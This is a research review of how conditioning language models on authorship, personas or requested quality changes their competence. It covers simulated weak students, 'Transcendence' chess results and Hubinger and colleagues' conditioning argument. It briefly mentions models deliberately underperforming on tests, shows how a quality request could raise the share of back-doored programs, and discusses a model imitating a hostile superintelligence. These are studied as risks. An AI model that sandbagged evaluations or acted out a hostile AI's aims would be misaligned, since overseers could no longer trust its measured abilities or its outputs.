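Unlike the models in most of these experiments, a coding agent can usually edit the existing code, run tests and read error messages. This should greatly reduce the harm from a faulty beginning, since the agent can repair the line that CodeGen had to leave unchanged. Dinh and colleagues found some evidence for this when they added a rewriting step and performance partly recovered, though most of the loss remained.

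It is uncertain whether the Codex effect survives in current models. OpenAI had trained Codex only to predict code, whereas today's coding models have had extensive post-training that rewards working programs. If post-training makes a competent author the default, a few bugs in the context should shift the estimate less than they did in 2021. Such training can remove a closely related effect, as it did in the Qwen3 thinking models. But those models only had to keep a running total, which is very different from maintaining software. They also seem to have ignored their context, which an agent can't do when it must study a codebase to extend it.

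An agent could fail in a bad codebase without imitating anyone, because tangled code with misleading names is difficult for skilled programmers too. Poor performance there would therefore not show that the effect survives. A fair test would use two versions of a codebase that behave identically, one well written and one badly written, and ask the agent for a new component that depends on neither. More bugs in the component written beside the bad code would suggest that the agent was either imitating an implied author or confused by the code, and a version with strange but correct code would help to distinguish these explanations. The test would also have to score errors separately from style, because users often want an agent to follow a project's existing conventions, even ugly ones.

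## Telling a model to play someone less able

The buggy code in the Codex experiment only implied a careless author. A user can also tell the model outright to answer as a struggling student or a small child. Trainee teachers could practise on simulated students, and test designers could try out questions on them before testing real pupils. Both uses require the model to make the kinds of mistakes a real novice makes.

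### Weak students in mathematics

In *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked seven post-trained models to play middle-school students who were good or bad at mathematics. The models answered 100 word problems from GSM8K, a standard set of school-level exercises, three times each. In early trials, one-sentence descriptions of an above-average or below-average student produced identical answers, so the researchers wrote much longer ones. They described the weak student as someone who makes careless errors, misreads questions, lacks confidence, counts on fingers and gets anxious. They also told the model to make realistic mistakes of these kinds and label them with comments.

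The table shows the share of correct final answers. For the "revised" column, the model reviewed its first answer, judged how well it fitted the weak student, and rewrote it.

| Model | No persona | Weak student | Weak student, revised | Contrast with good student (1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 46.3% | 46.0% | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6% | 79.3% | 49.7% | 2.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 74.0% | 27.0% | 2.9 |
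| GPT-3.5-turbo | 76.7% | 75.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.6% | 92.0% | 90.7% | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 79.3% | 74.0% | 2.5 |
| o1 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 2.7 |

The effect ranged from a 28.7-point loss for the smaller Llama model to no change for o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Ability does not explain the difference, since Claude and o1 both scored 99.0% without a persona. The good-student persona changed no model's accuracy by more than 3 points.

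The last column measures how differently the weak and good students reasoned on their first attempts. GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problem and scored the contrast from 1 (none) to 3 (strong). Its scores correlated fairly well with human ratings (0.77). By this measure, o1 played the weak student better than GPT-4o did, although o1's accuracy had not changed. Its weak student hesitated and made mistakes, then corrected them before the final answer. Senthil Kumar and colleagues saw this in other models too, and suggest that training a model to reflect on mistakes leads it to correct even those it was told to make. If GPT-4o saw the labelled comments when judging, they may have inflated the contrast.

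The accuracy figures were also sensitive to additions to the prompt. Adding a weak student's sample answer, with faulty logic and a wrong result, raised the accuracy of four of the seven models, even though it should have made the request clearer. Claude's accuracy went from 74.0% back up to 93.3%. When the researchers added a description of the student's racial background, Claude's accuracy after revision rose from 27.0% to between 88% and 91%, depending on the group. So the 27.0% doesn't look like the stable ability of a character that Claude was simulating.

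A fall in accuracy here mainly shows how closely a model follows an instruction to make mistakes. Senthil Kumar and colleagues say they were not trying to reproduce realistic students, and they had no answers from real students for comparison.

### Newer models and real pupils

*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) uses about 71,800 real responses from 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6, who read short texts and answered questions with fixed options. The researchers asked six models to answer as a typical Norwegian fifth-grader, adding only that the student "may not always answer correctly".

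The pupils whose answers served as the standard got 68.7% right. GPT-5.4 got 97.4%, Gemini-3.7-Flash got 98.5%, and even the weakest simulator, Mixtral-8x22B, got 95.6%. The simulated pupils' scores also varied too little, with nearly all close to perfect, while real pupils' scores vary widely. Random guessing averaged only 37.8%, but its distribution of scores was closer to the pupils' than any model's was. Writing the instructions in Norwegian did not help.

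Balog and Bakken conclude that greater capability makes the simulation less realistic. The more capable models did score higher, but all six scored within three points of each other. The main comparison also gives no scores without the persona, so the persona may have lowered accuracy a little or not at all. The result shows that giving a model an age to play and general permission to be wrong leaves almost all of its ability in place. It doesn't show that GPT-5.4 would stay near 97% if told exactly which mistakes to make, because the prompt was much milder than the one Senthil Kumar and colleagues used.

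Other comparisons with real students give less uniform results. In *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (2025), Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar placed 11 models on the same ability scale as American students in grades 4, 8 and 12, using 489 questions from a national assessment. With no persona, the strong models beat the average student in every grade. Telling a model which grade to imitate changed its performance, but no combination of model and prompt matched the average student across subjects and grades. Some weaker models performed close to real students without being told to imitate them, because they were not very good at the questions.

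In an earlier method, Benedetto and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 a skill level from 1 to 5 and asked which option a student at that level would choose. The results changed when the researchers reworded the prompt in unimportant ways. This is a more serious weakness than the one raised in *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (2026), which takes the level-5 student's score of 90%, against 92% for the model with no level, as a sign that prompting pushes every student towards the ceiling. The best student should score near the ceiling anyway. A follow-up by Thuy, Benedetto and colleagues, *Simulating Student Interactions for Virtual Pretesting with In-Context Learning*, describes the match between such role-play and real students as limited and improves it by putting examples in the prompt.

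More precise instructions also seem to help. *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students* (2026) specifies which skills the student has and lacks, and finds that models can then get questions wrong selectively. Claude followed the instructions best, then GPT-4o, then DeepSeek, despite DeepSeek's strong mathematics. All the questions were multiple choice, so a model could answer wrongly just by picking another option.

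Three buggy functions in the prompt made Codex write worse code without any request to do so, while an explicit request barely affects much stronger models. One likely reason is that post-training rewarded correct answers whatever the prompt looked like. Another is that the request implies a different author. One capable adult might write "You are simulating a 5th-grade student" to another, so the text that follows may reflect an adult's idea of a child. A page of a child's own work would be more direct evidence that the author is a child.

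### Simulated children

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024) tried both kinds of signal in *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*. They had GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 play children aged one to six in 1,296 short conversations with a parent. Some prompts stated the child's age. Others first asked the model, as an expert in child psychology, what children of different ages understand about other people's minds. A third set of prompts began with about 100 lines of a real conversation with a child and never mentioned an age.

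Each conversation led up to a question about a false belief. In one version, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. His mother moves it to a drawer, and the parent asks where Maxi will look when he returns. Three-year-olds often say the drawer, because they don't separate what Maxi knows from what they know. Most children answer correctly by about four and a half.

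Overall, older simulated children gave more correct answers and spoke in longer, more complex sentences. GPT-3.5-turbo followed this pattern on the Maxi question, but GPT-4 mostly answered it correctly even when simulating a one-year-old. That result is slightly less odd than it looks, because the scores excluded irrelevant replies, and GPT-4's one-year-olds gave many of those. The researchers suspect that post-training made GPT-4 too accurate, and would have preferred to use its base model, which OpenAI had not released.

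Including transcripts of real children in the prompt affected the answers even though the transcripts never gave an age. In their discussion, Milička and colleagues call this prompt the most effective, but their abstract singles it out as one where GPT-4 was too accurate. It probably worked for GPT-3.5-turbo and less well for GPT-4, since their conclusion lists it among the best prompts only for GPT-3.5-turbo. That would fit the idea that a sample of an author's work is a stronger signal than a description, but that heavy post-training can override it.

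Two replies show how the simulation can go wrong. Asked where Maxi would look, one simulated one-year-old answered "Cup-cup! Choco!", which sounds like a baby but correctly names the cupboard. In the other reply, the simulated child said "Cupboard!", and the model added a note presenting this correct answer as a typical failure, explaining that a two-year-old would not yet understand what Maxi believes.

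The published results also don't show how the models produced their errors. Maxi's chocolate is one of the best-known tests in psychology, and the researchers assume it was probably in the training data, along with the ages at which children pass it. A model could therefore simply recall how three-year-olds usually answer. A new problem that children find equally hard would be a better test.

### What a character should not know

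Some limits concern knowledge instead of skill. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, give the example of a model playing a six-year-old who, when asked for the melting point of iron, replies that it is 1,538 degrees Celsius. The model only had to make the child say "I don't know", which is easier than inventing a believable wrong answer to a sum. By contrast, Milička and colleagues describe GPT-4 playing a father with no calculator, who could not give an exact answer to a sum. Their prompt stated the limitation, whereas the model playing the six-year-old had to infer that the child wouldn't know about metals. Each example is a single conversation, so they don't show how common the problem is.

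The same difficulty arises with characters from the past. Suppose a user asks a character living in 1900 who won the First World War. Naming any winner would show knowledge from after 1900. A puzzled reply is less informative, because the question reveals that the war came later. The user could instead ask how long the next great European war will last and which countries will fight in it. A person in 1900 could only guess, so consistently correct guesses would show that later facts were still shaping the character's answers.

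### Whether the errors are a novice's

A simulated student could score 68.7% and still not resemble a fifth-grader if it failed the questions that children find easy. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls the underlying problem the competence paradox. Developers train a model to be broadly capable, then ask it to behave like someone who knows only part of a subject. The prompt doesn't make the model unlearn the methods a novice wouldn't know, so its attempts at a novice's reasoning may still follow an expert's steps, with mistakes added.

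Their paper contains no experiments, but it sets out three requirements for simulating a novice faithfully. Suppose a student adds fractions by adding the tops and then the bottoms, so that 1/2 + 1/3 becomes 2/5. First, the simulated student should make this mistake whenever it applies, and give 2/9 for 1/4 + 1/5. Second, the mistake should follow from the student's supposed beliefs, and should persist when the question is reworded or the conversation gets longer. Third, the simulated student should perform at the expected level on everything else, without using methods it hasn't learned or failing at random. Almost none of the personas described above define a misconception in this way, so their errors can meet the first requirement only by luck.

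Most of the evidence suggests that models imitate students' actual errors poorly. *StudentSim* (2026) cites work by Scarlatos and colleagues that found simulated students differed systematically from real ones in how often they solved problems and in the types of error they made. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) found that models playing novices wrote smooth, overconfident accounts of their reasoning, whereas real beginners hesitate, try things and leave questions unresolved. A more detailed prompt made the accounts even smoother and longer. The paper suggests this happens because most worked solutions in the training data come from experts, who leave out their false starts.

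Unlike these smooth novices, the ones in the mathematics study were hesitant, but Senthil Kumar and colleagues had listed the signs of hesitation in their prompt, so the models only had to act them out. Acting out assigned traits also risks exaggeration. In *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), by Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, the models that followed assigned personality traits most closely portrayed people high and low in a trait as more than six standard deviations apart. Psychologists already consider a difference of two standard deviations huge.

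Other researchers build the limitation into the system instead of describing it in the prompt. To imitate a child's limited working memory, Balog and Bakken let the model extract only a fixed number of statements from a text, then make it answer from those statements alone. They report that this brings its scores much closer to those of real pupils. The model doesn't have to simulate ignorance of the omitted information, because it lacks that information when it answers. But it still chooses the statements with a skilled reader's ability, so it may keep different ones than a child would.

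*PS²* (2026) instead trains a second, weaker model to make conceptual and procedural errors and blends its predictions with a strong model's. *StudentSim* trains each simulator on one real learner's records and tests it on other records from the same learner. Both change a model's weights, so they go beyond conditioning in the narrow sense. They are closer to the chess systems than to a persona prompt, because the models learn from examples what weaker performance looks like.

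### Three outcomes and the evidence for each

A model asked to play a weak character can give strong answers in a weak style, give deliberately wrong answers, or faithfully simulate someone with limited ability. "Deliberately" here means only that the model uses its knowledge of the right answer to choose a wrong one, without implying any motive. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) similarly objects to the word "downplay" in Milička and colleagues' title because it suggests that the model itself is holding back when it is only simulating someone less able.

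| Evidence | Weak style, strong answers | Deliberate wrong answers | Faithful limited ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Close to the model's own | Depends on how firmly the prompt asks for mistakes | Close to that of the people imitated |
| Questions failed | Few, and hard for the model too | Little relation to what novices find hard | Those that novices find hard |
| Errors on similar problems | Rare, or corrected | Change from one problem to the next | Repeat the same misconception |
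| After teaching the missing step | No change | Depends on whether the prompt still asks for mistakes | Improves on problems that need the step |

Scoring the answers separately from the style is enough to detect the first outcome, and o1's weak student is a clear case. Claude's revised answers look more like the second. Its accuracy fell by 47 points when the prompt asked it to fit the part better, but the same request made almost no difference when the prompt also mentioned race. This is hard to explain if the character had a stable level of ability. No study described here fully demonstrates the third outcome in a language model given only a prompt. GPT-3.5-turbo's simulated children come closest, though their answers may be memorized.

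Very low scores can help identify deliberate errors. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who guesses will average 25 and will score 10 or less fewer than once in a thousand attempts. A simulated student who scores 10 must be using some information about which answers are right. But the student may not know the right answers, because a real misconception can also produce scores below chance if the questions offer the matching wrong answer. Three-year-olds do this when they consistently choose the drawer. To distinguish a misconception from deliberate errors, one would have to check whether the wrong choices are the ones real novices prefer. Models can also underperform on tests on purpose, so a low score is weak evidence of low capability even when nobody has asked for a weak character.

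Finding the right answer in the model's internal activations would not distinguish the second outcome from the third either. Maia-2 still represents simple facts about the board at low ratings, yet it learned its weak moves by predicting those of weak players. Jiao and colleagues warn that their results do not show deliberate concealment or establish that language models work in the same way. The two outcomes differ in whether the model needs the right answer to produce the wrong one. The student who adds tops and bottoms gets 2/5 without ever working out that the sum is 5/6. If researchers could block the steps by which a model finds 5/6, a faithful simulation of that student would still answer 2/5, while a model that had been avoiding the right answer could no longer identify which answer to avoid.

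## Whether conditioning can exceed the best author in the data

A simple calculation suggests that a model can't produce better work than the best author in its training data. In the invented example of expert and novice programmers, no signal could bring the error rate below the experts' 5%. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this bound in *Transcendence*. They assume that all the experts face the same questions and that each answer in the data comes from an expert picked at random. A model that fits such data exactly will get the average of the experts' scores, which can't exceed the best expert's score. More data would not help, since the proof already assumes an unlimited amount.

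The bound holds only if the model samples its answers from the predicted distribution unchanged. Users often lower the temperature, a setting that raises each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution as it is, and at temperatures near 0 the model almost always gives its most probable answer.

### A vote among players with different weaknesses

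Suppose five chess players of equal strength each find the best move in a position 40% of the time and make a favourite mistake the other 60%. If the five mistakes all differ, a model trained on the players' games gives the best move a probability of 40% and each mistake only 12%. The best move is then the most probable one, although every player usually misses it. If all five make the same mistake, that mistake has a probability of 60% and is the most probable move instead.

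| Temperature | Best move chosen, mistakes differ | Best move chosen, mistake shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 96% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

*Transcendence* proves that a model beats its best expert at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if it would do so by always giving its most probable answer. This condition holds, for example, when the data come from a single expert who knows the right answers but sometimes picks at random, or from a group of experts who are each perfect in one area and guess elsewhere.

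Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on Lichess games from 2023. They trained three 50-million-parameter networks on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. The training data included each game's moves and result, but no ratings. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500, although the paper elsewhere gives a figure closer to 1450 for the 1000 network. The network capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap.

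The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. Each network's rating comes from 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, the weakest rated about 1550. So the researchers inferred the networks' strength from games against stronger engines and didn't test the networks against the kind of people they had learned from.

For the network capped at 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to near 0 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. The share of moves that matched the engine's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. The improvement was small in most positions and large in a few, as one would expect if the vote mainly removed occasional blunders.

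Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model failed at 1500 because random slips explain much of the gap between 1000- and 1500-rated players, but less of the gap between 1500- and 2000-rated players. They found that players' moves in common positions varied less as the rating cap rose. This only weakly supports their explanation, since stronger players' moves may vary less simply because they agree on good moves. But the explanation fits the result for Allie, which, without search, fell short of the strongest players even when it always chose its most probable move. Choosing that move works like a vote among players, which can remove errors they make at different times but can't replace calculation that the network doesn't do.

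The gain came only from changing how moves were chosen from the networks' predictions, since the networks had no rating to condition on. Conditioning on an author could even undo the gain. If the prompt identified one of the five invented players, the most probable move would be that player's usual mistake. A direct test of conditioning would add ratings to the training games, request a rating above the cap and leave the temperature at 1, but *Transcendence* has no such experiment.

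### Specialists and combinations

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the voting effect skill denoising and describes two other ways to outperform every source: skill selection and skill generalization. The researchers tested all three with simulated experts who wrote paragraphs about fictional people, places and other things. Each expert had a different mixture of true and false facts. After training on the paragraphs, a language model had to complete sentences that stated the true facts. Because the names were invented, it could not have learned the answers in pretraining.

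In the denoising experiment, each expert knew as little as 20% of the facts and made errors independently of the others. With 100 such experts, the model completed over 80% of the sentences correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. At temperature 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

In skill selection, the experts can face different questions. Suppose a lawyer gets 90% of legal questions and 20% of cryptography questions right, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On an even mixture of questions, each scores 55%. If they wrote equal amounts about both subjects, a model trained on their text would also score 55% at temperature 1. But if each wrote 90% of the text on their own subject, the model would score 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 20%, or 83%, still at temperature 1. The model gives more weight to the lawyer on legal questions because the lawyer wrote most of the legal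 text.

For two experts *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues prove that the model can beat both at temperature 1 only if

average of (score of *a* − score of *b*) × (share of *a* − share of *b*) > 0

where the shares are the probabilities that each expert wrote the text on a given question. In other words, the better expert on a question must tend to be the one who writes about it more. In their experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough experts who wrote mostly about what they knew, the model's accuracy came close to 100%, and it fell as the experts wrote more outside their fields. The experiment may overstate the effect of selection alone. Its purpose was to cover misconceptions that many people share, but the simulation drew each expert's errors at random, so voting could have helped as well.

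Conditioning can trigger this route, and the question itself is often the signal. A reliable label for the author would raise the score in the example from 83% to 90%, but only if the label changed with the subject. Using a lawyer's label on every question would bring the score back to 55%. The law personas in Luz de Araujo and Roth's study similarly did well on law and poorly on other subjects.

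Skill generalization covers questions that no single expert can answer. One expert may know who founded a company and another where that person was born, but neither can say where the company's founder was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on single facts and 80,000 two-step facts, each within one expert's knowledge. The model answered 34% of the questions that required facts from two experts, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as guessing the most common answer of the right type. More varied wording in the training paragraphs raised the model's score to 37%.

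When the model wrote out the intermediate step, its accuracy rose above 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns generalization into selection, because each step then requires a fact that some expert knew. Users can prompt a model to work in steps, so conditioning can help here too, although it does so by specifying a method rather than the author's skill. Without written steps, the model's accuracy grew with the number of two-step examples in training, which a prompt can't increase.

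### The price of asking for rare quality

The bound on signals about the author doesn't apply to signals about the work itself. An expert programmer who makes an error on 5% of lines will still write a faultless 100-line program about once in 169 attempts (0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0059). A perfect model would make errors on 5% of lines if asked for a program by this expert, but none if asked for a program known to be faultless. The target return is also a signal about the work, which is how the Decision Transformer found near-optimal paths in data from random walkers. The Seaquest score may be another case of a model beating the best example in its data.

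The price of such a request depends on how rare the result is. Let *P*(x) be the probability of output *x* for a given task, and let *E* be the set of outputs good enough to satisfy the request, with total probability *p*. Conditioning on *E* removes all the other outputs and scales up the rest:

P(x | E) = P(x) / p if x is in E, and 0 otherwise

The usual measure of how far one distribution has moved from another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Here it is the average of log₂(P(x | E) / P(x)) over the outputs that remain. The ratio is 1/*p* for every one of them, so the divergence is

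log₂(1/p) bits

A result that occurs once in 1,024 attempts therefore takes 10 bits to select, and each further halving of its probability *p* takes one more. Later bits raise quality by less. If quality followed a bell curve, 10 bits would reach work about 3.1 standard deviations above the average, and 20 bits would reach only about 4.8.

Drawing outputs from the unconditioned model until one is good enough gives the same distribution and takes 1/*p* draws on average, where *p* is the probability that a single output is good enough. AlphaCode does something similar when it generates programs and tests them. A conditioned model has to produce a good output in one draw and without a test, so its weights must already encode the difference between good outputs and the rest.

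Conditioning can also make unwanted outputs up to 1/*p* times as common. If one program in 100,000 contains a hidden back door and all such programs meet a one-in-1,024 quality standard, conditioning on that standard could raise the share with back doors to about 1%. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* discusses this trade-off for quantilizers, systems that pick at random from the best fraction *q* of a trusted distribution. It concludes that quantilizing offers little advantage over the underlying generative model, because any increase in power brings a matching increase in danger. RyanCarey (2021), in *RyanCarey's Shortform*, adds that a model like GPT-3 can count as a quantilizer, but with a *q* equal to the tiny probability that a person would write the prompt, which makes the safety guarantee very weak. However, much of that improbability comes from the prompt's subject and wording,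 so it is a poor guide to the quality requested.

### Why rare requests are unreliable

A real model has to learn rare quality from examples, and a smaller *p* leaves fewer of them. *Beyond Linear Diffusions* (2025) describes this problem for diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise in stages. A rare condition may have few training samples or none. The paper's method, which is adapted to extreme values, did better than standard diffusion models on two artificial datasets and one financial one. Beyond the range of the data, a model can only extrapolate, as return-conditioned agents do when their targets are too high.

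False signals also matter more as *p* falls. Suppose every excellent document contains a certain claim of excellence, and so does one in 1,000 of the others.

| Share of documents that are excellent | Cost of the request | Excellent examples per million | Share of documents with the claim that are not excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 bits | 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,024 | 10 bits | 977 | 51% |
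| 1 in 1,048,576 | 20 bits | 1 | 99.9% |

Even a perfect predictor given only the claim would produce mostly ordinary work in the last row. An imperfect one adds its own errors, and if it mistakes a small share of ordinary work for excellent work, those errors will also outnumber the real examples of excellent work once *p* is small enough.

Hubinger and colleagues prompted a version of GPT-3.5 with the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model wrote that no single solution exists and described in general terms what one might involve. When they presented the text as a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research group, the model wrote that it had a full solution. They point out that this may or may not have been the model's best attempt at one. The model had also been through post-training, so its answers are imperfect evidence of how a model trained only to predict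 text would respond.

### When an AI is the most likely author

If no human author is likely to have produced the requested work, a good predictor should give weight to other explanations. Hubinger and colleagues argue that AI authorship will increasingly be one of them. In 1990, an exceptionally strong chess game would most likely have come from top human players, but by 2022 it would almost certainly have come from a machine. They expect the same shift in other fields as AI systems improve and more of their writing enters the training data. One version of GPT-3.5 ended an article about the future of AI with a statement that an AI had written it, though here too post-training may have affected the result.

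Conditioning on an AI author could let a model exceed the best human author, since it would no longer be imitating a person, but the model's own capability would still limit the imitation. Hubinger and colleagues worry mainly about the imitated AI's aims. They think that if the model predicts what a hostile superintelligence would write, even an imperfect prediction could be dangerous to follow.

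Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to there being a superintelligence that would deliberately produce whatever the user asks to see. If people would produce the requested work with a probability of 1 in 100, the AI accounts for only about 1% of the cases in which the work appears. If people would produce it with a probability of one in a million, the AI accounts for about 99%. The two explanations are equally likely when people would produce the work with a probability of about 1 in 10,000, or 13 bits. These figures are invented, and the crossover depends on the assumption that the AI would almost certainly fake the requested work. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that if the AI were less likely to fake it, users could request rarer work before the AI became the likelier author.

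The paper considers several replies to the concern that the model will attribute very advanced work to an AI. The model might instead infer some ordinary difference in the world, for example that the research field is further advanced than the user thought, which would make the work less surprising. Users could also describe a world in which AI progress had stopped, perhaps because a disaster had destroyed the chip factories. But if the model thinks a superintelligence may already exist and could fake that evidence too, no description will make it think this less likely than it did at the start. Developers could remove AI-written text from the training data, but the filter would have to be very reliable, and an AI could still influence what people write.

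Their most practical reply is to ask for less. A user would make increasingly demanding requests, measure the results and stop when they no longer improve, because asking for more than the model can do adds risk without adding ability. Splitting a project into many modest requests also keeps each one plausible, although every extra sample is another chance for the model to imitate a hostile author. Feeding the results back into the model can recreate the problem, since a year's research appearing overnight is itself unlikely.

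The argument depends on the model inferring authorship well from subtle evidence, and the results with names and expert personas give little sign that current models do so reliably. The argument also needs some adjustment for assistants, because their usual character is already an AI and an AI author is therefore not unusual for them. The concern for assistants is that a demanding request might bring out a different AI with worse aims, and none of the competence experiments described here measured this.

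### Raising the limit by further training

Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This training changes the weights, so it is not conditioning in the narrow sense, and it can raise capability as well as effective competence.

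The distinction is less sharp in theory, and the broader sense of conditioning that Hubinger and colleagues use includes reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model. With a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the ideal result is

new probability of x ∝ P(x) × exp(reward of x / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Like conditioning, this reweights outputs that the original model could already produce, and outputs with zero probability stay at zero.

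In practice, repeated training can go much further than a single prompt. Suppose each round finds a one-in-1,024 improvement and makes it the model's normal behaviour. Ten rounds would then move the distribution by up to 100 bits after roughly 10,000 attempts. Drawing a result that rare from the original model would take about 10³⁰ attempts. A prompt might in principle still produce that result, but only if the weights already contained what was needed to recognise it.

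Reinforcement learning also doesn't need a skilled author to imitate, as long as the results can be scored. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and, as Zhang and colleagues note, surpassed the leading engine of its day. A reasoning model that outperforms human experts may also owe its advantage to reinforcement learning, so its scores are not evidence that asking a model for expert work can produce better work than that of the best expert in the data.
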